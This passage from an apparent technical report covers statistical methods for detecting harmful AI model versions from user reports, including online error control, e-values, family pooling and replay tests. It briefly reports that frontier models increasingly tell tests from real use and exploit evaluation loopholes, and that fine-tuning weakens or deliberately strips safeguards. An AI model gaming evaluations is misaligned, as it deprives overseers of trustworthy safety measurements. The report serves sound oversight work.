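Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg, as described so far, require knowing the number of tests in advance. A company that keeps releasing versions doesn't know that number, so it needs an online procedure, which decides on each hypothesis without knowing how many will follow.

Tian and Ramdas (2019) note in *Online control of the familywise error rate* that Bonferroni extends easily to this case. The company gives each new test a smaller share of the error limit, and the shares never add up to more than the whole. For example, it could use the shares 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, where test number t gets 1 ÷ [t × (t + 1)]. With a limit of 10%, the first test would run at 5%, the tenth at 0.09% and the hundredth at 0.001%. A harmful version released late would therefore be much harder to detect than one released early.

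Online control of the false discovery rate partly solves this problem, because each alarm makes later thresholds less strict. One method, LOND, multiplies a test's share by one more than the number of earlier alarms. After four alarms, the tenth test would have a threshold of 0.45% instead of 0.09%. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, proved that a class of online rules stays within its limit if the p-values of harmless cases are independent of all the others.

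The tests are unlikely to be independent, because version B's test may still be running when version C arrives, and both may use reports from the same users. Xu and Ramdas developed e-LOND, which uses e-values and stays valid however the tests depend on each other. In the example, the tenth test would require an e-value of 1,100 if there had been no earlier alarms and 220 if there had been four. With p-values, the same guarantee would require a significance level 2.9 times stricter at the tenth test and 7.5 times stricter at the thousandth. PuLSE's accuracy test relies on Xu and Ramdas's result.

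Versions already in use can also become harmful, for example after a server fault. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey of methods for monitoring many sources of data, explains that strict false discovery control makes the alarm threshold rise over time. The alarm may therefore take very long if a version changes late. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) instead uses a criterion called "error over patience", which relates errors to the length of monitoring. Its method runs a detector similar to a CUSUM chart for each source and applies a multiple-testing rule to all of them.

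The closest work on AI versions is about approving them, not about user reports. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) treats successive updates to a medical AI as a series of online tests. It studies the danger of bio-creep, in which a product gets gradually worse because approval errors add up. If ten updates each make the software 5% more harmful than the one before, the last is 63% more harmful than the original. In simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies with no limit on errors. Two policies that limited errors controlled it without blocking many useful updates.

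That result may not hold for a real product. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such procedures limit errors only if the distribution of the data stays the same. The distribution of user reports changes as people's standards and reasons for using a chatbot change.

### Shared models and shared complaints

The 1,000 tests in the example are not independent. Several versions may share a base model, and a bad week for a company may raise complaints about all its products. This doesn't change the expected 49.5 false alarms, but it makes them cluster. A company could see few false alarms for months and then have a month in which almost every alarm is false.

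Bonferroni is valid under any dependence between the tests, because the probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. Benjamini–Hochberg is valid if the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a small p-value in one harmless test must make small p-values in the other tests more likely. A shared base model could have that effect. Tests that compare versions' shares of reports tend to do the opposite, because if one version's share rises, the others' combined share must fall. A company with both effects in its data would struggle to prove that the condition holds.

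A stricter variant, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, works however the tests depend on one another. It divides the error limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is about 2.9 for ten tests and 7.5 for 1,000. For the ten p-values in the table, the procedure raises two alarms, the same as Bonferroni.

In *False discovery rate control with e-values*, Wang and Ramdas (2020) proposed a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that needs no such correction. Their procedure, e-BH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and gives each a threshold equal to the number of tests divided by the product of its rank and the error limit. For ten tests at 10%, the thresholds are 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and so on. Suppose the four largest e-values are 90, 60, 40 and 12, and the rest are below 5. The third is the last to reach its threshold, so the procedure raises alarms for the three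 largest. Bonferroni would require 100 for every test and raise no alarms.

The proof is short:

1. If e-BH raises R alarms among K tests with limit α, every alarm has an e-value of at least K ÷ (α × R).
2. Each false alarm adds 1 ÷ R to the share of alarms that are false. By step 1, that is no more than α × its e-value ÷ K.
3. The share of false alarms is therefore at most α ÷ K times the sum of the e-values of all harmless pairs.
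4. Each of those e-values averages at most 1, so their sum averages at most K. The expected share of false alarms is at most α.

Dependence between versions doesn't matter, because the average of a sum of e-values is the sum of their averages even when the e-values depend on one another. The company can also stop at any time, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains. If the decision to stop depends on reports about all the versions, each bet has to be fair given all those reports, so a bet on B has to take into account the reports about C.

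The disadvantage of e-BH is lower power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) says that e-BH's actual false discovery rate is often far below the limit, so it misses harms it could have detected. Wang and Ramdas suggest multiplying the e-values by a "boosting" factor if their distribution for harmless cases is known, and say that factors from 1.3 to 10 are common in simplified examples. The distribution for user reports is rarely known well enough for this.

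### Harms found by reading the reports

Companies often discover a kind of harm by reading reports, then test whether it is unusually common in those same reports. This makes false alarms more likely. Suppose B's reports could fall into 200 narrow topics, each averaging five reports a month. Someone notices 12 reports about epilepsy tablets in one month and creates a category for them. If the topic had been chosen in advance, 12 or more reports would occur by chance in only 0.5% of months. But if the topics vary independently, at least one of the 200 will reach 12 in about 66% of months.

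The simplest remedy is to use the first month's reports to choose the category and the next month's to test it. An alarm threshold of ten reports then gives a 3.2% chance of a false alarm. If B's true average is 12 such reports a month, the test has a 76% chance of raising an alarm. The true average is probably below 12, though, because the company picked the category in a month when its count was high. A warning to users between the two months could also prompt more reports and spoil the test.

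PuLSE also tests its features only on later posts, so an administrator can look at the old data before choosing which features to follow. This delays detection, because the posts that raised the suspicion don't count as evidence for it.

A company that can't wait for later reports could instead split its existing ones at random, using half to find categories and half to test them. Duplicate reports have to go in the same half. The same news story would still affect both halves, so this method is less convincing than a test on later reports.

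If the categories already existed, the company may be able to select among them without new data. Suppose it has an e-value for each of the 1,000 pairs and picks 50 that look worrying. Wang and Ramdas show that it can run e-BH on those 50, however it chose them, if it reduces the error limit in proportion to the share it picked, in this case from 10% to 0.5%. This doesn't help with a category invented after reading the reports.

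### Choosing a threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on what the company will do after an alarm. Let p be the probability that a version is more harmful, given the evidence so far. Let M be the cost of a missed harm, meaning the harm that acting now would prevent, and let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile if the expected benefit, p × M, exceeds the expected loss, (1 − p) × F. That gives:

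p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose an inquiry costs $10,000 in staff time, and finding a harmful version early prevents $200,000 of harm. The company should open an inquiry whenever p is above 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. Each alarm in the 1,000-pair example has a 14% chance of being true, so each justifies an inquiry. Investigating all 57.5 alarms costs $575,000 and prevents $1.6 million of harm, $200,000 for each of the eight true alarms.

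A rollback requires stronger evidence. Suppose that withdrawing a harmless version costs $600,000, and that withdrawing a harmful one immediately, instead of waiting a few days for the inquiry, prevents $200,000 of harm. A rollback is then justified only if the probability that the version is harmful exceeds 600 ÷ 800, or 75%, and the first alarm isn't enough to show that.

Engineers could put the same questions to both versions. If this check shows a difference for 90% of harmful versions and 3% of harmless ones, a positive result multiplies the odds of harm by 30. The odds rise from 8:49.5 to 240:49.5, a probability of 83%. This assumes the check's errors are unrelated to errors in the reports. After a positive result, the company should withdraw the version.

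If the harm could be fatal, the company might value preventing a few days of it at $6 million. The threshold for a rollback then falls to 9%, so the company should withdraw the version after the first alarm and investigate afterwards.

These amounts are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on. The company pays for an unnecessary rollback, but users suffer most of the harm when it misses a harmful version. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore set its threshold too high. To calculate p, the company also has to estimate how many versions are harmful, perhaps from the results of past inquiries.

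### Sensitive or strict thresholds

The case for sensitive thresholds is that a popular chatbot can harm many people before the evidence becomes strong, while investigating an alarm may be quick. The Datalink's staff had feared that false signals would overwhelm them, but they dismissed most of the nine false ones fairly quickly. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) examined those signals and concluded that some of the causes were preventable and had been corrected. They thought other causes would occur in any system of this kind.

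Strict thresholds are useful because investigators have limited time. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025) describes how European regulators required makers of COVID-19 vaccines to compare reported cases of many conditions with the number expected without vaccination. In early 2021, some monthly reports covered more than 45 conditions and contained about 300 estimates. By the end of 2023, some companies were producing over 600. In some estimates, observed cases exceeded expected cases, but none of those that prompted further assessment led to a confirmed harm. Serradell and colleagues think this work may have drawn attention away from reading individual cases, which is how the real signals of 2021 emerged.

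This experience is a good argument against investigating every ratio above 1, a very low threshold, but weaker evidence against a properly corrected test. Many of the 600 estimates were repeated analyses of the same condition under different assumptions. Some assumed that people had reported only a quarter of cases, which makes the ratio four times as high. Serradell and colleagues also worked for vaccine makers, which would benefit from looser requirements.

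Their account of myocarditis shows why it is hard to run fewer tests. The initial comparison found no excess cases, but separate analyses by age and sex later found a clear excess in young men. If a company tested each of its 1,000 pairs in ten groups of users, it might find harms that an overall average hides, but it would have to correct for 10,000 tests and would have fewer reports in each.

A company can use a sensitive threshold to decide which reports staff read first, and a strict one to decide whether to withdraw a version before anyone has confirmed the fault.

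### Biased reports

All these corrections for multiple tests assume that the company knows how many reports a harmless version should receive, and they cannot fix a wrong estimate. Most of the Datalink's nine false signals came from errors in the data, differences between the groups compared, changes in how doctors recorded diagnoses and similar problems. A stricter threshold might have removed some of them, but it would also have made real harms harder to detect.

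Suppose a newspaper story makes version B's users 50% more likely to report anything. If each of the 50 kinds of harm normally draws 200 reports, each now draws about 300, roughly seven standard deviations above normal. All 50 tests would raise a false alarm even with a Bonferroni correction for a million hypotheses. With Benjamini–Hochberg, those 50 alarms also loosen the p-value threshold for the other 19 versions, from about 0.01% to over 0.5%, so a few of their tests will probably raise false alarms too.

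Even a small bias can invalidate the guarantee of an e-value. Wang and Ramdas show that if harmless cases have an average e-value above 1, the limit on false discoveries rises in proportion. In the betting test, suppose a harmless B receives 22% of reports instead of 20% because its users complain slightly more. Each report then multiplies the average e-value by 1.025, which brings it to about 12 after 100 reports. A false discovery limit of 10% becomes 118%, which guarantees nothing, although the actual share of false alarms may be much lower.

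Before correcting for the number of tests, a company should therefore correct the expected number of reports, for example with a frozen reference or a negative control.

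## Can reports expose a fine-tuned version with few users?

User reports can rarely expose a harmful fine-tuned version with few users, because it gets too few reports for a test to detect the harm. In the earlier example, version A gets 20 reports per million conversations, 5 of them true and 15 false, and a version with twice the harm rate gets 25. Over 50,000 conversations, a fine-tuned version would get an average of 1 report if its harm rate matched A's and 1.25 if its harm rate were twice as high.

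If a harmless version gets one report on average, the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms under 5% is four reports. A harmless version reaches that threshold 1.9% of the time, and one that does twice the harm reaches it 3.8% of the time. Lowering the threshold to two would catch the harmful version 36% of the time but flag a harmless one 26% of the time.

### How much usage a test needs

Suppose the company knows the normal report rate from a widely used base model, and wants 80% power with a one-sided false alarm limit of 5%. If nobody makes false reports, it can find the necessary usage with exact Poisson probabilities:

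1. If the version has n million conversations, the company expects 5n reports at normal harm and 10n at doubled harm.
2. With n = 2, those averages are 10 and 20, the same as the weekly counts in the report's first example.
3. As shown there, a threshold of 16 reports keeps false alarms just under 5% and gives 84% power, which is enough.

Reports come in whole numbers, so statistical power rises unevenly with usage. It reaches 80% at about 1.8 million conversations but doesn't stay above 80% until about 2 million.

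With false reports, the counts are large enough for a normal approximation:

1. The expected counts are 20n and 25n, with standard deviations of √(20n) and √(25n).
2. For a 5% limit, the threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations above 20n.
3. For 80% power, 25n must lie 0.842 standard deviations above the threshold.
4. Therefore 5n = 1.645 × √(20n) + 0.842 × √(25n).
5. Dividing by √n gives 5√n = 7.356 + 4.208 = 11.564, so n is about 5.3.

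A version with 50,000 conversations a month would need almost nine years to reach 5.3 million. By then it would have caused over 1,000 harms, twice as many as A would have caused. If the comparison version were equally small and its report rate were unknown, each version would need about 11 million conversations.

A tenfold rise in harm is much easier to detect. The version then receives 65 reports per million conversations, of which 50 are true and 15 are false. The second row uses exact probabilities because the counts are too small for the normal approximation.

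| Harm compared with A | Conversations needed, no false reports | Conversations needed, with false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Twice | 2 million | 5.3 million |
| Ten times | 86,000 | 140,000 |

Even a tenfold rise would usually go unnoticed in a version with 50,000 conversations. Such a version would receive 3.25 reports on average and reach the four-report threshold 41% of the time.

Drug researchers face the same limits. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* says that even studies of very large populations probably lack the power to detect many important side effects. When cases are few, a higher background rate makes detection much harder. *Generalised weibull model-based approaches to detect non-constant hazard* used simulated patient records to test for side effects by their timing. With 50 or fewer reactions, all early in the observation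 period, one test found 78% of the real effects when the background rate was 1%, but 37% when it was 5%.

### Why small versions matter

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, had 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*. Many derive from a few base models. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen family had over 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its site, with 180 to 210 added each day, in a report quoted by Constellation Research. Some of these derivatives are only compressed copies, so neither figure is a count of fine-tuned versions alone.

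Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when nobody intends it to. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that as few as 100 harmless training examples can severely damage that behaviour. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on ordinary datasets such as school mathematics and code, and more harmful requests then got past their safeguards. Both models are old, and obeying a malicious request is a different failure from giving a patient bad advice. Still, a developer can't assume that a fine-tuned version is as safe as its base model.

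Other people remove the safeguards on purpose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable them. Users who chose such a version because its safeguards were disabled are unlikely to report it for doing what they wanted.

### When a few reports are enough

One or two reports can be strong evidence if the harm is so distinctive that almost nobody would report it by mistake. Suppose a fine-tuned pharmacy assistant sends customers to a fraudster's phone number. If false reports of that complaint arrive once per 100 million conversations, the chance of receiving even one false report from 50,000 conversations is 0.05%.

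When the background rate is low, a single report is convincing, but a user still has to send one. If the assistant gives out the number in 100 conversations per million, it does so five times on average in 50,000 conversations. If users report 5% of those cases, the chance of at least one report is 22%. At 1,000 conversations per million, the chance is 92%.

Regulators have identified many drug harms from individual reports. Stricker (2018), in *Adverse reaction signal detection methodology in pharmacoepidemiology*, lists practolol, a heart drug that caused a rare scarring of the abdominal lining, among the drugs recognised as harmful after countries set up national reporting systems. Stricker considers those systems, together with the medical literature, the most effective way to recognise new side effects. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* describes a review which found that about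 two-thirds of the FDA's major drug-safety actions in 2009 relied on such reports. That figure shows how useful reports were when the FDA acted, but it doesn't measure how many harms went unreported.

A transcript that others can reproduce is even stronger evidence. If a user submits the question that led to a dangerous answer, and the fine-tuned version repeats that answer in 30 of 100 attempts while the base model never does, the number of reports hardly matters. The attempts show that the version can do harm, though not how many users ask that question.

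Several reports from one small deployment can also stand out. Suppose a clinic's staff have had 2,000 conversations with a fine-tuned version. At the normal rate they would send 0.04 reports on average, and three or more would occur by chance about once in 100,000 such deployments. The calculation assumes that staff report independently and as often as other users. If training made them report ten times as often, three or more reports would occur by chance in 0.8% of such deployments. Colleagues also talk to each other, so three reports could come from one incident.

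### Pooling versions by descent

Combining reports from related versions can reveal a shared fault even when no single version has enough users to reveal it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees. One tree has an IBM Granite 3.1 base model and 146 derivatives. If each derivative had 50,000 conversations, together they would have 7.3 million conversations and, at A's rate, 146 reports. If all the derivatives did twice the harm, the expected number of reports would be about 183, and a test on the total would have roughly 89% power. The normal rate would have to come from other families, because a fault inherited from the base model would also affect the base model's reports.

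A hierarchical model pools the reports but still gives each version its own estimate. It works like the shrinkage described earlier, except that it pulls each version towards its parent instead of towards the average of the whole database:

1. Take the parent's estimated report rate, divided by the normal rate. Call this ratio m.
2. Choose a number k for how closely versions resemble their parents. With k = 4, a version's ratio typically differs from its parent's by about 50%, and with k = 25 by about 20%.
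3. Calculate the version's own ratio as (k + observed reports) ÷ (k/m + expected reports).

Suppose an intermediate version has a ratio of 1.5, and someone trains it further. The new version's estimate also starts at 1.5, so the company has a reason to check it before its users have reported anything. If k = 4 and the new version receives no reports when one was expected, its estimate falls to 1.09.

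The same calculation can hide one bad descendant among harmless ones. The next table shows two versions that do ten times the normal harm and descend from a parent with a ratio of 1. The small version happened to receive four reports, slightly more than the 3.25 it would receive on average.

| Version | Expected at normal harm | Received | Ratio without pooling | Pooled, k = 4 | Pooled, k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
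| 50,000 conversations | 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| 5 million conversations | 100 | 325 | 3.25 | 3.16 | 2.80 |

The large version stands out however its relatives behave, but the small one looks almost normal if the company assumes that relatives are very similar. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found a significant resemblance within families, but it didn't compare how often the models harm their users. An unusual training set might make one version much worse than all its relatives.

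*Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy* used a model that pulled estimates for centres with few observations hardest towards the group average. *Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality* found that models with this kind of pooling flagged fewer hospitals as unusual than models without it. This could mean fewer false alarms or more missed problems.

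A company can reduce the risk of overlooking a harmful version by allowing for a separate group of very harmful ones, as DuMouchel's method does. If 2% of fine-tuned versions do ten times the normal harm and the rest are normal, receiving four reports where one is expected raises the probability that a version belongs to the harmful group from 2% to 19%, which is enough to justify a check that takes little effort.

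### Testing the family or its members first

Testing the family before its members works well when they all share a fault, but badly when only one is faulty. In the Granite example, a family test has 89% power if every derivative does twice the harm. If only one derivative is faulty and does ten times the harm, the expected total rises from 146 reports to about 148. The family test then raises an alarm about 7% of the time, hardly more often than if no derivative were faulty.

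Testing the members first wouldn't reliably catch a faulty version with few users. A Bonferroni correction for 146 tests raises each member's threshold from four reports to seven, and the faulty version reaches seven only 5% of the time. The company could split its false alarm limit evenly between the family test and the member tests, which protects against both kinds of fault but weakens both tests. If it tests members only after a family alarm, it still has to correct for the number of members, because one harmful version can set off the family alarm and lead to false alarms about its harmless relatives.

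A tree-based scan statistic removes the need to choose a level of grouping in advance. As *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* explains, the method searches single items and groups of related items together, and corrects for the large number of overlapping tests. For drugs, the tree usually consists of diagnoses, so one search can cover both a specific bowel disorder and digestive diseases in general. For AI, the tree could consist of model versions, with branches that follow their lines of descent.

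*Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* gives the formula. Adapted to versions, c is the number of reports about a branch and x is its usage, while C and X are the same quantities for the whole tree:

evidence = c × ln(c ÷ x) + (C − c) × ln[(C − c) ÷ (X − x)]

The search considers only branches with a higher report rate than the rest of the tree. Subtracting C × ln(C ÷ X), which is the same for every branch, makes the numbers easier to read.

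Suppose a family has 200 reports from 10 million conversations. One branch, a fine-tuned version with nine descendants, has 25 reports from 500,000 conversations, where 10 would be expected at the family's overall rate. The evidence is 8.5 for this branch and 2.6 for a single member with 4 reports from 50,000 conversations, so the search selects the branch. The company sets the alarm level by simulation, as with MaxSPRT, but records the highest evidence found anywhere in each simulated tree.

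This method has long been used outside AI. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* reviewed 44 studies, including 10 applications to drug safety and 16 to vaccine safety. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* searched trees of related virus and bacteria samples in New York City for emerging COVID-19 variants and salmonella clusters. Those trees are the closest parallel to model descent. No published study appears to have applied the method to reports about families of AI models.

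AI family trees are also less reliable. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the base model that an uploader names on Hugging Face as the most reliable evidence of descent, but uploaders can leave it out or get it wrong. Casper and colleagues say that tracing descent across the whole site with current methods would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. Some versions merge several models, so they have more than one parent and don't fit on a simple tree.

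### Openly released weights

A company that hosts fine-tuned versions for its customers can count conversations and collect complaints. Once someone publishes a model's weights for download, nobody can do either for all the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer has no central place to observe how people use, adapt or redistribute the model.

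Download counts are a poor substitute for conversation counts when calculating a version's report rate. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that a Hugging Face download is a request for one of a model's designated files. The count includes automated systems that fetch the same model repeatedly. A single download may also serve a hospital with thousands of patients or go unused. A version with 10,000 downloads could therefore have had almost any number of conversations.

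Users of open models have no common channel for reports. Someone who uses an app built on an open model will probably complain to the app's maker, who may not know which earlier version introduced the fault. Someone who runs the model on their own computer may have no report button. To combine these complaints, app makers would have to record the exact weights they use and share their reports.

When people upload the same model under different names, reports about it are split among the copies. If ten people each upload a copy and each copy has 50,000 conversations, each will receive about one report at the normal rate. Together the copies have 500,000 conversations, enough to detect a tenfold rise in harm. Investigators can easily match identical files, but further training or compression changes them. Some developers embed hidden marks in a model's output to make it traceable, but Casper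 and colleagues report that common modifications can make these marks undetectable.

According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face are of versions at least two steps removed from their base model. A fault in such a version may come from any of those steps, and the person who introduced it may have no contact with the version's users.

Tse and colleagues suggest indirect monitoring, such as watching publicly hosted descendants of a model and sharing warnings between organisations. This could reveal a type of failure but not how common it is. Even a correct warning has less effect than it would for a hosted chatbot. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update for everyone, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can roll back every copy of an open model or guarantee that users will install a fix.

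### Testing the version directly

When a fine-tuned version has few users, testing it with questions is usually much better than waiting for reports. Suppose the base model gives dangerous answers to 2% of questions about stopping medication, and the fine-tuned version does so for 4%. Asking each model about 900 such questions would detect the difference with 80% power, using the same one-sided 5% limit. Detecting a doubling of harm from reports would take millions of conversations, and people would have been hurt by then.

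Much of that advantage comes from choosing the right subject to test. If testers used a random sample of ordinary questions instead, the rate of harmful answers would again be only 100 per million. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 100,000 questions, even if the judges never made a mistake. That is still a twentieth of the usage needed to detect it from user reports when none are false, because testers see every harmful answer and users report only 5% of them.

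A direct test that doesn't find a fault can also put an upper limit on how often the fault is likely to occur. Nayak (2010), in *The significance of case reports in biomedical publication*, says that detecting an event rarer than one in 1,000 patients takes a study of over 3,000 people, which he considers impractical. Asking a chatbot 3,000 questions is practical, and if a fault occurs in one answer in 1,000, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

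Testing has become less reliable, however. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They recommend repeating the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or method of release. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open model families from 2025 and found that only that of OpenAI's gpt-oss included a test of what the model does after someone tampers with it.

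Like tests before release, direct tests cover only harms that somebody has thought of. A single good report can alert testers to one they missed. If the brother of the woman with epilepsy sends in her conversation, testers can ask the fine-tuned version hundreds of variations of her question the same day, rather than waiting for another user to have a seizure.

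## How is an alarm traced to the version itself?

To trace an alarm to a version, investigators must first identify the weights, system prompt, settings and servers that produced the reported answers. They can then test whether version A would have done less harm in the same situations. A mistake in either step could lead the company to withdraw good weights while a faulty prompt or server stays in use.

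### What a product name can hide

OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant twice in March 2026 without renaming it, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In January, the company had used a new system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 that involved modified system prompts for the Grok chatbot on X.

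The model can also change in the middle of a conversation. When paying users reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.4 mini, which they can't select from the menu. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, conversations that had begun with it continued on newer models. A user may therefore name the wrong model when reporting a harmful answer.

A change in settings is just as hard to see. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at the Standard and Light settings and, by mistake, at Extended too. It restored Extended on 4 February, so for 25 days people who chose that setting got less thinking under the same label.

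Developers who connect to a model through an API, the interface for other companies' software, get more exact names. Providers differ in how much they guarantee about a name.

| Provider and type of name | What can change under it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, model IDs | Request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, but not the weights |
| Anthropic, short aliases for models before the 4.6 generation | The weights, when a newer dated version appears |
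| OpenAI, `chat-latest` | The weights, at each update |
| Google, "stable" names | Usually nothing |
| Google, "latest" names | The weights, after two weeks' notice by email |

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* tells developers that if a stable model ID starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. This is plausible, but Anthropic would be responsible if the weights were bad. Google promises to notify developers by email, but those emails don't reach people who use its app. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the Gemini app showed no sign of the change when Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025.

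OpenAI's *Changelog* records the first `chat-latest` in May 2026 and new versions in June, August and October. OpenAI lists no dated versions under that name, so a developer who saved only the name would need the date of a response to tell which version wrote it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists only one undated name. A model's behaviour can change even if its name and weights stay the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the two models received images and kept both names.

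A report that could separate these causes would record:

- the exact model behind each answer, after any alias, router or fallback
- the system prompt and the version of the app
- settings such as reasoning effort
- the platform and type of server
- the time of each message
- the earlier messages, saved memories and tool results the model received
- any experiments that included the user's account

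Users know almost none of this. ChatGPT will name the active model if they ask, but the company has to attach the rest automatically.

### How wrong labels hide a harmful version

Suppose version B draws twice as many reports per conversation as version A, but a fifth of the conversations labelled B actually used A, and reports about those conversations are also labelled B. B's apparent rate is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 times A's. Detecting a ratio of 1.8 takes about 50% more data than detecting a ratio of 2.

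Other labelling errors do more damage. The table sets A's true rate at 1 and B's at 2, and gives both versions equal use.

| Labelling error | A's apparent rate | B's apparent rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A fifth of the conversations labelled B used A | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A fifth of the conversations under each label used the other version | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Usage is correct, but a fifth of B's reports name A | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.14 |

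The last row is the most likely when the company knows its usage exactly but users have to guess the version. Wrong guesses can also create a false alarm. If the new version, B, is no more harmful than A but users blame it for a fifth of A's harm, A's apparent rate falls from 1 to 0.8 and B's rises from 1 to 1.2, a ratio of 1.5.

A fault that affects a small part of the traffic is hard to detect even with perfect labels. If it affects 1% of requests and makes harm ten times as common in them, the overall harm rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 times normal. In the earlier example, 10 million conversations produced 50 true reports and 150 false ones. The fault would raise that total from 200 to 204.5, and a test with a 5% false alarm limit would detect it about 8% of the time.

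Suppose the fault affects only one platform, which handles exactly that 1%. The platform would normally produce 2 reports on average but now produces 6.5. A test on that platform alone has a 63% chance of raising an alarm. If the company tests five platforms and corrects for running five tests, the chance is still 47%.

Counting complaints separately for each platform would have helped diagnose the misrouting of Claude requests in 2025. According to Anthropic, the misrouting affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak, but the peak was 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock, and less than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic told developers at the time that models with the same date were identical on every platform, so if complaints had risen only among its direct customers, the weights would have been an unlikely cause.

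The same reasoning works for products. In the 2026 Claude Code case, Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API was unaffected, which pointed to the software around the model. The three faults had affected different groups of users on different dates, so the combined complaints looked like one vague decline. Splitting the data works only if the fault follows a category the company has recorded.

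### Checks on the reports

Removing duplicate reports takes little time and can end an investigation at once, because it can reveal that one angry user or one script produced the alarm. It can't show whether the remaining reports are true.

Reviewers can read the transcripts to remove false reports, including complaints about the price or about a model the company has retired. They shouldn't know which version wrote each answer, because someone who expects B to be dangerous may judge it more severely. Reviewers see only the conversations that people chose to report, so they still can't tell whether a version caused more harm or its users were just more likely to report it.

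### Replaying the prompts

Investigators can give the same questions to both versions, which removes the effect of users' willingness to report. They should change one component at a time and ask each question many times, because a model's answers vary. The next table uses invented numbers to show how many of 100 answers to a question about stopping epilepsy tablets were dangerous.

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
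|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | 2 | 2 |
| **New weights** | 2 | 20 |

Neither change is dangerous alone, so the company could undo either one. Real faults can combine this way. Anthropic found that its length limit for Claude Code hurt code quality when combined with other changes to the prompt. Its engineers isolated the limit by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each.

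The choice of questions can bias a replay. Suppose versions A and B each give dangerous answers to 1% of medical questions, but not to the same ones. If investigators replay only the questions that users reported about B, B will fail most of them and A about 1%, even though the two versions are equally harmful. In a fair replay, investigators also include questions reported about A, or use a random sample of all conversations instead. They count only new answers, because the reported questions were chosen for their original answers.

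Long conversations cause another problem because the user's later messages respond to B's earlier answers, so version A would be continuing a conversation it might never have had. Investigators can stop just before the first dangerous answer and compare what each version writes next, but they then miss any difference in how the versions lead a user to that point.

A version may still be faulty even if a replay doesn't reproduce the fault. A fault that appears in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 attempts. Anthropic reported that the token-selection fault in Claude depended on what else the server was computing and even on whether engineers had debugging tools on. The bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

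A replay also requires the old version. A company can keep a copy, but outsiders lose access when the company removes that version from the API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the `chat-latest` versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 among the models the company began to phase out in May 2026.

### Sampling conversations that nobody reported

The company can also compare versions without relying on reports by using the audit described earlier, in which people judge a random sample of conversations. The company can sample subjects such as medicines more heavily, as long as it does so equally for both versions. The comparison is still unfair if B's users ask riskier questions than A's.

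Privacy limits who may read the sample. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations without identifying details. It then groups similar summaries and shows staff only the groups above a minimum size. This protects users, but it could also hide a harm that occurred only five times.

Automated filters can search all conversations, so they can detect a problem even if no user complains. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deployment because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. But the update was meant to improve the length of answers, and if it made them longer, the filter had more text to flag. The increase in flags would then exaggerate any increase in harm per conversation.

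### Random assignment

Randomly assigning users to A or B during the same weeks makes the two groups similar and exposes them to the same publicity. This rules out most explanations for an alarm other than the version itself.

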